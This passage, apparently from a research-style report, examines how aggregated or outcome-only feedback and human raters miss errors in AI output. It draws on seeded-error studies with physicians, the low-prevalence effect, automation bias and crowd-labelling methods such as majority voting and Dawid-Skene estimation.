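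*On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) treats the task as a regression on sets and shows that the error in predicting the proportions of new sets depends only mildly on set size. However, a model can predict proportions perfectly without identifying any bad items. If exactly one in five stories in every set is bad, the model can simply answer "20%" each time. Training a model to judge individual items is harder with larger sets. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) derives a limit on how noisy each training adjustment can be, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to set size.

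In multiple-instance learning, a set counts as bad if any item in it is bad. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives the example of drug research, where chemists can observe the effect of a group of molecular shapes but not which shape caused it. As *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (2019) explains, every item in a good set must be good, but all we know about a bad set is that at least one item in it is bad. If the set A, B, C is good and the set A, B, D is bad, then D must be bad.

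This kind of label largely avoids the dilution because a single bad item changes the whole label, as it would under the worst-item rule with no noise. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) proved that the number of labelled sets a learner needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of set size, whatever type of model it uses. But under the mean rule, the number of ratings needed to detect one bad item grows with the square of set size.

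That suggests asking raters "Is anything here false?" instead of asking for an overall score. But raters would sometimes be wrong. If a rater misses the false story D in the set A, B, D, all three stories are treated as true. False alarms also become more likely as sets get longer. A rater who wrongly objects to 5% of true statements, with each error independent of the others, would reject 23% of sets of five true statements and 64% of sets of 20.

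The items in a set may also depend on one another. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) describes earlier work on a simple model that marks an item as positive when its measurements fall within certain ranges. Learning such a model is feasible when the items in each set are independent, but NP-hard when they are not, which means no known efficient method solves every case. The items in a recommender's list are unlikely to be independent, because the recommender picks them all for the same person.

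### One score for a chain of steps

Similar questions arise when a model solves a problem in many steps and receives one score at the end. Researchers call this outcome supervision. In process supervision, the model receives feedback on each step. Step-by-step labels take far more human effort, so it matters whether final scores can replace them.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that in some conditions they can. In their model, each of H steps earns a reward and the learner sees only the total. The learner then searches for step rewards whose totals best match the recorded ones, much as in the example with stories A, B and C. It can use these estimates in any training method that expects step-level rewards. The error in judging a new version of the model is at most proportional to

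H^1.5 × √(C × L / n)

where n is the number of scored solutions and L depends on how many possible reward functions the learner considers. To keep this limit constant, n has to grow with the cube of the number of steps. That is expensive, but much better than exponential growth.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation and how often that step appears in the scored data. If a solution consists of ten independent yes-or-no choices, made at random in the scored data, and the new model always chooses yes, then each of its choices appears in half of the data. C is therefore 2, even though the model's complete sequence of ten appears in only one of 1,024 solutions. Jia and colleagues' main advance was to show that the data needs to cover only the individual steps, not the complete sequences.

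The proof depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. Otherwise, an overestimate for step 3 could cancel an underestimate for step 7 and leave the total correct. When many solutions reach the same situation and then continue differently, such errors make some of the totals wrong. The news stories had to appear in varied sets for the same reason.

That condition is often hard to meet for language models. If a situation includes all the text so far, two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions, so C in the example would rise from 2 to 1,024.

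In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up on models that collect new data as they learn, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) again found that final scores were almost as good as step scores when coverage was good. But they also constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the reward when only the total reward is given, compared with quadratically when each step has its own reward. Outcome supervision can therefore be unsuitable even for short tasks.

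Adding up rewards is also the wrong measure when every step has to be right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is about 37%. A model trained to maximise the total reward could produce solutions that usually fail even though nearly every step is correct.

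Emadi also proves that final outcomes can contain very little information about early steps. Each later step may blur the difference between a good start and a bad one, for example when solutions that began differently end up in similar places. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step m places from the end is at least roughly

1 / (Δ² × η^m)

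where Δ² measures how much difference the step makes at first. With Δ² at 0.1 and η at 0.9, a million outcomes can reach back about 110 steps. With η at 0.7, they reach back only about 32. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, because in Emadi's setting the coverage ratio itself grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

A list of five news stories is not a chain in this sense, because reading the fifth story doesn't change the first. Its scores are affected by dilution but not by this decay. Scores for a long chatbot answer can be affected by both if later statements build on earlier ones.

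When a program can check the final answer, developers can also evaluate a step by restarting the model many times from just before and just after it and comparing the success rates. Jia and colleagues show that the difference between these rates is a valid reward for the step, whichever model does the restarts. They also show that using only the success rate after the step can train the wrong behaviour. The method suits mathematics better than open-ended writing, where a person would have to rate every restart. Emadi adds that restarts from the same point tend to resemble one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, no number of them can estimate the success rate more precisely than ten independent restarts would.

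The favourable results assume that the final score reflects what happened in the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and are rewarded only for the verdict. If the right verdict depends closely on which steps are correct, and the model usually reaches it, the reasoning must contain information about the steps, but it doesn't have to if the connection is loose. When raters don't notice that a statement is false, the error doesn't affect the score, so the regression that Jia and colleagues describe would assign the statement the same reward as a true one.

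## How often people catch an error inside otherwise good output

Researchers measure how often people notice errors by deliberately adding mistakes, called seeded errors, to good material and counting how many people find each one. Detection rates vary a lot with the task, but people, including trained professionals, often miss more than half of the seeded errors.

### Physicians editing drafted replies

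Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested physicians on a task close to their everyday work. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians edited each draft until they were ready to "send" it. Four drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them, according to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

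Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that last error, and with so small a sample, the true share who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

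Not all the misses came from physicians who approved the drafts without reading them closely, though some may have. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without any edits. At least 65% left each error in place. So for each flawed draft, at least 20% of the physicians, or four people, edited the draft and still sent the error.

Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four errors, which is weak evidence that this physician was unusually careful. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

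Ninety per cent of the physicians also agreed that the drafts as a whole were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These answers are like set-level scores for all 18 drafts, and they were not unreasonable, since 14 of the drafts were sound. But a developer with only these answers would not have learned that most physicians were ready to send the stomach-bug reply.

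Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This is plausible, but every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made if they had written the replies themselves. The two summaries also give no false alarm rate, which would be hard to measure here because a physician who edits a sound draft may only be changing its tone.

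### Small and large falsehoods

The physicians either fixed an error or didn't, but a rating scale can also pick up milder doubts. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used one to test whether people react more strongly to larger falsehoods. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote three versions of its answer to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one genuine, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. In one example, the colour white became pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one.

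Each of 419 online participants saw 18 answers, six of each version, but never two versions of the same answer. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Nahar and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as correct for a genuine answer and a rating of 1 or 2 as correct for a fabricated one.

| Version | Average accuracy rating | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked |
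|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 48% |

People can tell degrees of falsehood apart. The average rating fell by about 0.8 points at each step, and likes and dislikes followed the same order. The ratings are therefore more useful for training than one would expect from the 29% hit rate, because a model that learns from many ratings can use a difference in averages even when most people don't call the worse answer false.

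Still, the subtle fabrications received nearly two likes for every dislike. A developer who treated any answer with more likes than dislikes as a good example would train the model on these fabrications. Comparing the like rates of different versions of an answer would avoid this, but only if people had also rated a genuine answer to the same question.

The hit rates are better compared with the false alarm rate than with chance. Nahar and colleagues describe them as near or below the chance level of 40%, which is what someone would score by picking ratings at random. But people do not pick at random, and someone who generally trusts answers will score below 40% on false ones and above it on true ones. Only 28% of ratings for genuine answers were 3 or lower, and some of those were a 3, meaning "unsure", so the false alarm rate was below 28%.

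With every answer, about half of the participants also saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised the hit rate from 25% to 32% for subtle fabrications and from 48% to 57% for obvious ones. It did not lower the ratings of genuine answers, which averaged 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. However, two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, and a warning may help less when nearly all answers are sound.

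### Facts missing from a note

Omissions might be especially hard to catch, because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. Language models that act as judges do have this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave such models the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it, then measured how often a model scored a flawed note below a correct version, counting ties as half. As with AUC, 0.5 means no discrimination. Eight judging methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it lacked a fact.

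The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the output included something wrong or left something out. The comparison used only four errors, so it can't rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds.

Fox and colleagues also collected published figures for clinicians. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 radiologists on missing words that a reader could detect from the text itself. The radiologists found 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92%. In a third test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. Those two figures include texts without errors, so they don't measure the share of errors the physicians caught.

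Most of these clinicians did better than the physicians who edited replies in Biro and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the clinicians' main task was to find errors, while the physicians were also trying to answer a patient. The errors also differed, and nobody has tested both kinds of reader on the same ones.

Even large differences between reviewers are hard to interpret without seeded errors. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. Seeded errors would help settle this, because reviewers who miss known errors probably miss unknown ones too.

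The output into which experimenters seed errors may already contain errors. Before seeding errors, Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts. The models reported at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of seven to eleven per note. Their standard was strict and people did not check each finding, so the true number may be lower. But if an experimenter uses notes like these without correcting them, some apparent false alarms will be real errors that the experimenter didn't know about.

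### Why people miss rare errors more often

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first measured it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

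People miss more targets when targets are rare, for at least two reasons. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people become more reluctant to report a target, which lowers both their hit rate and their false alarm rate. They also decide more quickly that there is nothing to find. Eye tracking shows that they look at fewer objects before giving up, so they never look at some of the targets.

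Professionals also miss targets or hazards more often when these are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this among radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. According to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, an estimated 24% to 36% of the lesions that radiologists miss in mammograms lie in areas they did not search.

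The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer. This also increased false alarms. Having every rater look for the same rare error may not help either, since the effect makes them all more likely to miss it.

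Most of this evidence comes from images, but Orchinik's participants made mistakes on the rarer type of headline, which suggests that something similar happens with text. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* argues that such mistakes can result from people adapting sensibly to what they usually see.

Suppose false sentences strike a reader as odd four times as often as true ones. If half of all sentences are false, a sentence that seems odd has an 80% chance of being false. If only one in 20 is false, the chance is 17%, so a reader who accepts the sentence will usually be right. Accepting such sentences minimizes the reader's mistakes, but the developer loses most of the information about errors.

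Errors can be much rarer than that in practice. If chatbot answers contain 20 statements each, and one answer in ten has a single false statement, only 0.5% of statements are false. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets when targets were twice that common, and a gun in a bag is easier to recognise than a subtle factual mistake.

Seeded-error experiments may therefore overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary use. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts contained an error, as did 12 of Nahar and colleagues' 18 answers. How realistic these error rates are depends on the product. In a companion study of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, compared with errors in 22% of the drafts that Biro and colleagues showed physicians.

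### True beginnings and fluent prose

Errors in good output are rare, and the true statements around them may make them more believable. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) tested this with invented social media posts about sustainable living. Each post joined two claims with the word "therefore". One post went from the true claim that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses to the false claim that sustainability means putting the environment before people. Other posts put a false claim before a true one, or joined two true claims or two false ones.

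Each of 287 participants saw one post and rated how truthful and honest it was on seven-point scales. Posts that began with a true claim scored higher than posts that began with a false one. Whether the second claim was true made no significant difference.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this. Before the experiment, 383 students rated 61 statements, and the researchers used only false statements that people generally recognised as false. Yet participants rated a true claim followed by one of these false statements about as highly as two true claims. The rating rules in the previous section cannot produce this pattern because they all ignore the order of the items.

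Despite the name "half-truth effect", the experiment does not show that participants believed the false claim itself, because they rated the whole post. With about 72 people per version, it could also easily have missed a modest effect of the second claim. In a second experiment, with 425 participants and posts about genetically modified food, the pattern appeared in the first ratings only among people who were unlikely to see depth in meaningless sentences. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who accept almost anything would also accept a false opening. If the effect extends to longer texts, an error near the end of a chatbot's answer would lower its rating less than the same error in the first sentence.

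A related set of experiments is less relevant to this problem. Orchinik and colleagues found that blatantly false headlines made people more likely to believe unrelated, more ambiguous headlines, presumably because an ambiguous claim looks better by comparison with absurd ones. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments with nearly 5,500 participants in all. In each, some participants saw mostly outlandish headlines, with 58% to 80% implausible or false.

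Comparison with surrounding claims does not seem to be the stronger influence when output is mostly good. If it works in both directions, a doubtful claim should look worse among highly credible ones and be easier to find, but false headlines were harder to spot in Orchinik's mostly true feeds. The comparison effect matters more for the design of seeded-error tests, because a test full of crude errors might make its subtle ones more believable.

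Fluent writing may also make errors harder to notice by letting readers fill in what the text should have said. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, many physicians missed a typo in a medicine's name, perhaps because they knew the medicine and mentally corrected the spelling. But they may have missed it for other reasons, and direct evidence that readers correct text in this way is lacking.

The closest evidence comes from *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), in which people evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. But both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so fluency may not be why they missed the errors. A cleaner test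 would put the same error into a polished text and a clumsy one. Whether fluency hides errors matters more if training on ratings teaches models to write persuasively.

### When a wrong answer changes the rater's mind

People who rate machine output usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) measured how this affects their judgement. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to decide which of two photographs showed more people. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from a real machine-learning model. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these recommendations were wrong.

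| Task | Correct without a recommendation | Correct after a right recommendation | Correct after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowds | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. When the recommendation was wrong, people scored about 36 percentage points below their unaided accuracy on the same questions, and well below 50%.

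Many people who followed a wrong recommendation may have known very little about the answer, so they did not necessarily abandon what they knew. Suppose that each person either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. Unaided accuracy on the questions with wrong recommendations was 58.0% for animals and 71.4% for crowds, which would mean that people knew the answer 16% and 43% of the time. If those who knew always kept their answer and those who guessed always followed the machine, accuracy would fall to those same percentages.

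For animals, the actual figure of 21.9% is higher than the calculated one, so guessers who followed the machine could account for the whole fall in accuracy. For crowds, the actual figure of 35.4% is lower, so people must have abandoned correct judgements to follow the recommendations in at least 7% of cases. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real knowledge comes in degrees. But it shows that some of the lost accuracy came from people who had good reason to defer, since the models were right 72% to 93% of the time on wider sets of similar images.

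The participants could still tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent. They rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones. They also rejected more of the wrong ones when there was a visible sign of a problem, such as a blurry photograph or a model that gave both animals nearly the same low probability. In those cases, the rejection rate rose from 15.4% to 28.4% for animals and from 30.3% to 40.6% for crowds.

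Some participants could watch, or had to watch, short videos explaining the model's design, training data, accuracy and prediction for the current question. On average, the videos made them follow recommendations slightly more often and did not improve their accuracy when the recommendation was wrong.

Wrong recommendations were as common as right ones in this experiment, so it separates the influence of a recommendation from the low-prevalence effect. In ordinary use, a rater may face both problems at once, when errors are rare and the rater has learned to trust the recommendations because most have been right.

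### Not knowing, not noticing and not marking down

An error can leave a score unchanged for three reasons. The rater may lack the knowledge to recognise it, may overlook it despite having the knowledge, or may notice it and give the same score anyway. Suppose that 80% of raters have the knowledge, half of those notice the error, and 70% of those who notice it lower their score. Only 28% of raters will then mark the output down:

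0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

If these raters all take off the same number of points, the average score falls only 28% as far as it would if everyone marked the error down. By the formula in the previous section, detecting this smaller drop takes about 13 times as many ratings if the noise stays the same. The same 28% could also come from raters who all notice the error but mostly don't care about it, and a developer would need a different remedy in that case.

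Suresh and colleagues measured knowledge most directly, by also having the same people answer questions without the machine's help. Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants whether they knew the answers, because asking would have made them more alert. Some of the falsehoods their participants missed must have been beyond their knowledge, but the effect of the warning shows that inattention also played a part. The warning did not identify the false answers, yet people who saw it caught more of them without becoming more suspicious of genuine ones.

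Visual search is better for isolating failures to notice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, also appears when people look for a letter T among Ls. Everyone knows what a T looks like, so the extra misses cannot come from not knowing what to look for. Eye tracking also shows whether a person ever looked at the target. With text, however, a reader can look at every word of a false sentence without asking whether it is true.

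The clearest evidence on how people mark down a set for its bad items comes from Sharma and colleagues' film raters, who knew which films they disliked but mostly averaged those films into the set's score. Averaging is reasonable for films but more harmful for factual answers, because one dangerous sentence can make an otherwise excellent answer worthless.

In Nahar and colleagues' study, people usually seemed to object to a short answer once they thought it was false, but they often failed to recognise the falsehood. Participants rated 53% of the obvious fabrications as inaccurate and disliked 48% of them. For subtle fabrications, both figures were about 28%. The similar totals do not prove that people disliked the same answers they considered inaccurate, though the two responses were correlated. The warning made people dislike more false answers but did not significantly reduce the number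 they liked.

Raters can also notice a fact and underestimate its importance. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team graded how serious it would be to leave each of 24 facts out of a clinical note, and disagreed with an AI model's grade on 15 of them. After seeing the model's reasons, the physician raised five of those 15 grades to "critical". One was for a cough that, together with findings in the patient's calf, pointed to a possible blood clot in the lung. Fox and colleagues conclude that the physician gave too little weight to context in the first pass, which took less than eight minutes. But the physician knew the model's grades the second time and may also have been swayed by them, as Suresh and colleagues' participants were.

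### Where experts do better

Expertise helps most when people miss errors because they lack knowledge. A physician can recognise diabetic ketoacidosis from a short message, which a layperson is unlikely to do. But 15 of the 20 physicians left that error in place, so knowledge is not enough when the task or the draft draws attention elsewhere.

Visual search studies also show that professional experience alone does not guarantee a high hit rate. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists, whose targets can be as rare as 0.3%, and up to 95% for baggage screeners. The tasks are too different to rank these groups fairly. Hit rates can also vary widely within a single profession, as they did among Shen and colleagues'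 12 radiologists.

In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, the expertise that helped was in mathematics, logic and machine learning. The 19 participants who scored high on tests of all three were no better than others at judging animals and crowds without a recommendation. But when the recommendation was wrong, they did significantly better than three of the other four groups. Some may have been more sceptical of every recommendation, which would also have made them less accurate when the machine was right.

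Some evidence suggests that people with strong mathematics and logic scores used the available information better. In the animal task, they rejected more of the visibly doubtful recommendations after watching a video that showed the model's low confidence, while people with weak scores rejected fewer after watching it. Most of these differences were not statistically significant on their own, so the pattern is only suggestive.

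Participants judged their own expertise poorly. Those with low scores on the machine-learning test had rated themselves almost equally often at each of five levels, from "no knowledge" to "expert". A developer who recruited raters by asking how much they knew would have hired many low scorers.

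## When averaging many raters helps and when it makes things worse

When one rater misses an error, a developer can ask more people and combine their answers into a crowd label, for example by majority vote. This cancels random errors, which differ from rater to rater, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, which raters share, and can make them worse. The physicians in the previous section mostly erred by accepting drafts that were wrong, so a larger panel might have outvoted the few who noticed.

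### When a majority beats one rater

Suppose each of three raters judges an item correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Subtracting p, the accuracy of one rater, gives the benefit of asking three:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The majority vote of three independent raters is more accurate than a single rater if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. When each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

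The same holds for larger crowds. When two raters join an odd-numbered crowd, they can change its verdict only if it rested on a single vote. They rescue a wrong verdict if both are right and spoil a right one if both are wrong. Going from 2m − 1 raters to 2m + 1 therefore changes the accuracy by

C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters from 2m − 1. Only the last factor can be negative, so every enlargement helps when p is above one half, and every enlargement hurts when it is below.

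A rater who looks for errors has two values of p. On bad items it is the hit rate, and on good items it is one minus the false alarm rate. Someone can easily be right about most items and wrong about most of the bad ones. Take nine independent raters who each catch 30% of bad items and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. The results depend heavily on how many of them must object before the crowd label is "bad":

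| Flags required, out of nine | Bad items caught | Good items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 61% |
| 2 | 80% | 23% |
| 3 | 54% | 5% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 5 (a majority) | 10% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches a third as many errors as one rater working alone. Flagging an item whenever any rater objects catches nearly all of them, but if one item in 20 is bad, only 8% of the flagged items are bad. Requiring three raters to object raises that share to 35%.

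These raters provide useful information because they flag a bad item three times as often as a good one. Rejecting every item flagged by at least 20 of 100 such raters would catch about 99% of bad items and wrongly reject 0.2% of good ones, while a majority vote would catch almost no bad items. A developer can also preserve this information by training the model on the share of raters who flagged each item instead of on a yes-or-no verdict.

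### Raters who make the same mistakes

All of those figures assume that the raters err independently. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, an average over n raters is only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, nine raters are worth 2.6 independent raters and 100 are worth 3.3. No crowd of any size can exceed 1/ρ, which is the same limit that applied to restarts of a model from one point.

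Raters' answers are correlated whenever some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 55% of raters catch each of the obvious bad items, which make up half the total, and only 5% catch each of the subtle ones, which make up the other half. The average hit rate is still 30%, but the correlation between two raters' answers on bad items is about 0.3. Flagging an item when at least one of the nine raters objects now catches 68% of bad items, instead of the 96% it would catch if raters' answers were independent, and nearly all of the missed items are subtle ones.

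A majority vote of the nine would catch 31% of the errors, up from 10% when errors were independent. Each rater now catches the obvious errors slightly more than half the time, so voting helps with those, but it almost never catches the subtle ones. Crowd labels like these would seem fairly accurate in a test that used obvious, deliberately planted errors.

The formula also measures only how much an average varies. If every rater scores fluent answers a point too high, their average will be a point too high no matter how many raters there are.

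### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. If a developer knew each rater's error rates, better weights would be easy to calculate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate those rates without knowing any of the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where several people may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. With two possible labels, their method works like this:

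1. Make a first guess at the labels, for example by treating the share of raters who flagged an item as the chance that it is bad.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and use them to estimate how common bad items are and what each rater's hit rate and false alarm rate are.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each item is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For step 3, suppose we currently estimate that 20% of stories are false, that rater A flags 90% of false stories and 5% of true ones, and that raters B and C each flag 40% of false stories and 20% of true ones. Only A flags a certain story. Before any ratings, the odds that it is false are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A's flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. B and C did not flag the story, and each of those ratings multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The odds become about 2.5, which is a 72% chance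 that the story is false, even though two of the three raters did not flag it.

We can estimate raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers by measuring how often the raters agree with each other. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each rater is equally accurate on good and bad items, and their errors are independent, these figures fit accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. A agrees most with the others, so A must be the most accurate.

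The same three figures fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% just as well, because people who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as people who are usually right. The method has to assume one or the other, and its first guess usually determines which. If most raters are wrong about most items, it will therefore give the wrong labels with high confidence.

The method can still work when raters' only fault is that they flag too few items. Nine raters with a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% flag bad items more often than good ones, and with enough ratings the method can estimate these rates and stop requiring a majority of five flags. But when errors are rare, the estimates rest on little data. If a rater has judged 100 items and five were bad, the estimate of that rater's hit rate is based on only five judgements.

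Shared errors are a more serious problem. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the method's key assumption is that raters' labels are independent given the true label, and calls the model simplified but very useful in practice. If two raters copy from each other, they agree constantly, and the method counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. The method also ignores how hard each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, it would probably classify most items with subtle errors as good and then estimate the raters' hit rate at about 55%, when it is actually 30%.

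### Cancer cells that larger crowds missed more often

The low-prevalence effect pushes all raters in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how this affects crowd labels. They first re-analysed experiments in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous cells (blasts) and harmless ones. The students practised with feedback, then worked without it. Before each block of images, they learned what share would be blasts.

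When 10% of cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Epping and colleagues then built crowd labels by drawing one, three, five or seven judgements at random for each image and taking the majority. Larger crowds missed more blasts. When 90% of cells were blasts, larger crowds raised more false alarms. In the conditions with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts, individual error rates were below one half, and larger crowds missed fewer blasts and raised fewer false alarms.

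The majority-vote formula predicts this, since 51.1% is just over half. It also predicts a small effect, because a majority of seven would have missed about 52% if every student had been equally likely to miss every blast. At a realistic prevalence of 1% or less, individual miss rates could be higher and majority voting could do more damage, but the experiment didn't test prevalence that low.

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold items, whose right answers were already known. Users received feedback on these, and their scores on them decided the prizes. The other images needed labels. The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for two groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair,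 one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. For all four groups, 20% of the images that needed labels were blasts.

The probability answers allowed a further correction, called recalibration. If cells that raters rate at 30% turn out to be blasts 70% of the time, their answers are too low and a formula can raise them. The one used here was

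ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. The gold items show which values of α and β fit best. With α at 1 and β at 1.5, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 66%, while an answer of 5% becomes only 19%. Epping and colleagues fitted the formula to each rater separately, and then again to the averages of nine raters. The miss rates with 20% blasts among the gold items were:

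| Type of label | One rater | Crowd of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probability, corrected for each rater | 58% | About 55% |
| Probability, corrected for each rater and for the crowd | – | About 9% |

The crowd that answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts, slightly more than expected if the raters had made their mistakes independently. Nine independent raters who each missed 35% to 40% of blasts would miss between 17% and 27% by majority vote, so some of the crowd's misses were probably due to shared mistakes.

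Correcting each rater separately made the results worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that a single rater sees too few gold items for a stable correction, and that the correction can go too far when blasts are rare. Correcting the crowd's average used all of the gold answers at once and reduced misses to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms.

This correction works much like lowering the number of flags required. As long as α is positive, it does not change which of two images has the higher probability, so it leaves the crowd's AUC unchanged. It raises the crowd's probability for many blasts from just below 50% to just above. It helped so much here because the crowd had already ranked most blasts above most harmless cells. If raters see nothing wrong with a false sentence, they will give it the same probability as a true one, and this kind of correction cannot separate the two.

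Making half of the gold items blasts also reduced misses for every type of label, even though the images that needed labels were the same. It raised false alarms too, and the two kinds of error became much more equal. This is an improvement if missing a cancer is worse than taking a second look at a healthy cell.

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of crowd labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. The network trained on yes-or-no labels from the group with 20% gold blasts missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels, so it repeated most but not all of the crowd's bias. Among the networks trained on labels from the groups with 20% gold blasts, those trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts. However, the networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in the labels.

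The experiment tested one yes-or-no task. Its 750 images showed only 300 different cells, because the researchers added rotated copies of the harmless cells to make blasts rarer. Recalibration also requires enough gold items for a reliable fit and an expert to label them.

### Crowds that judge news well

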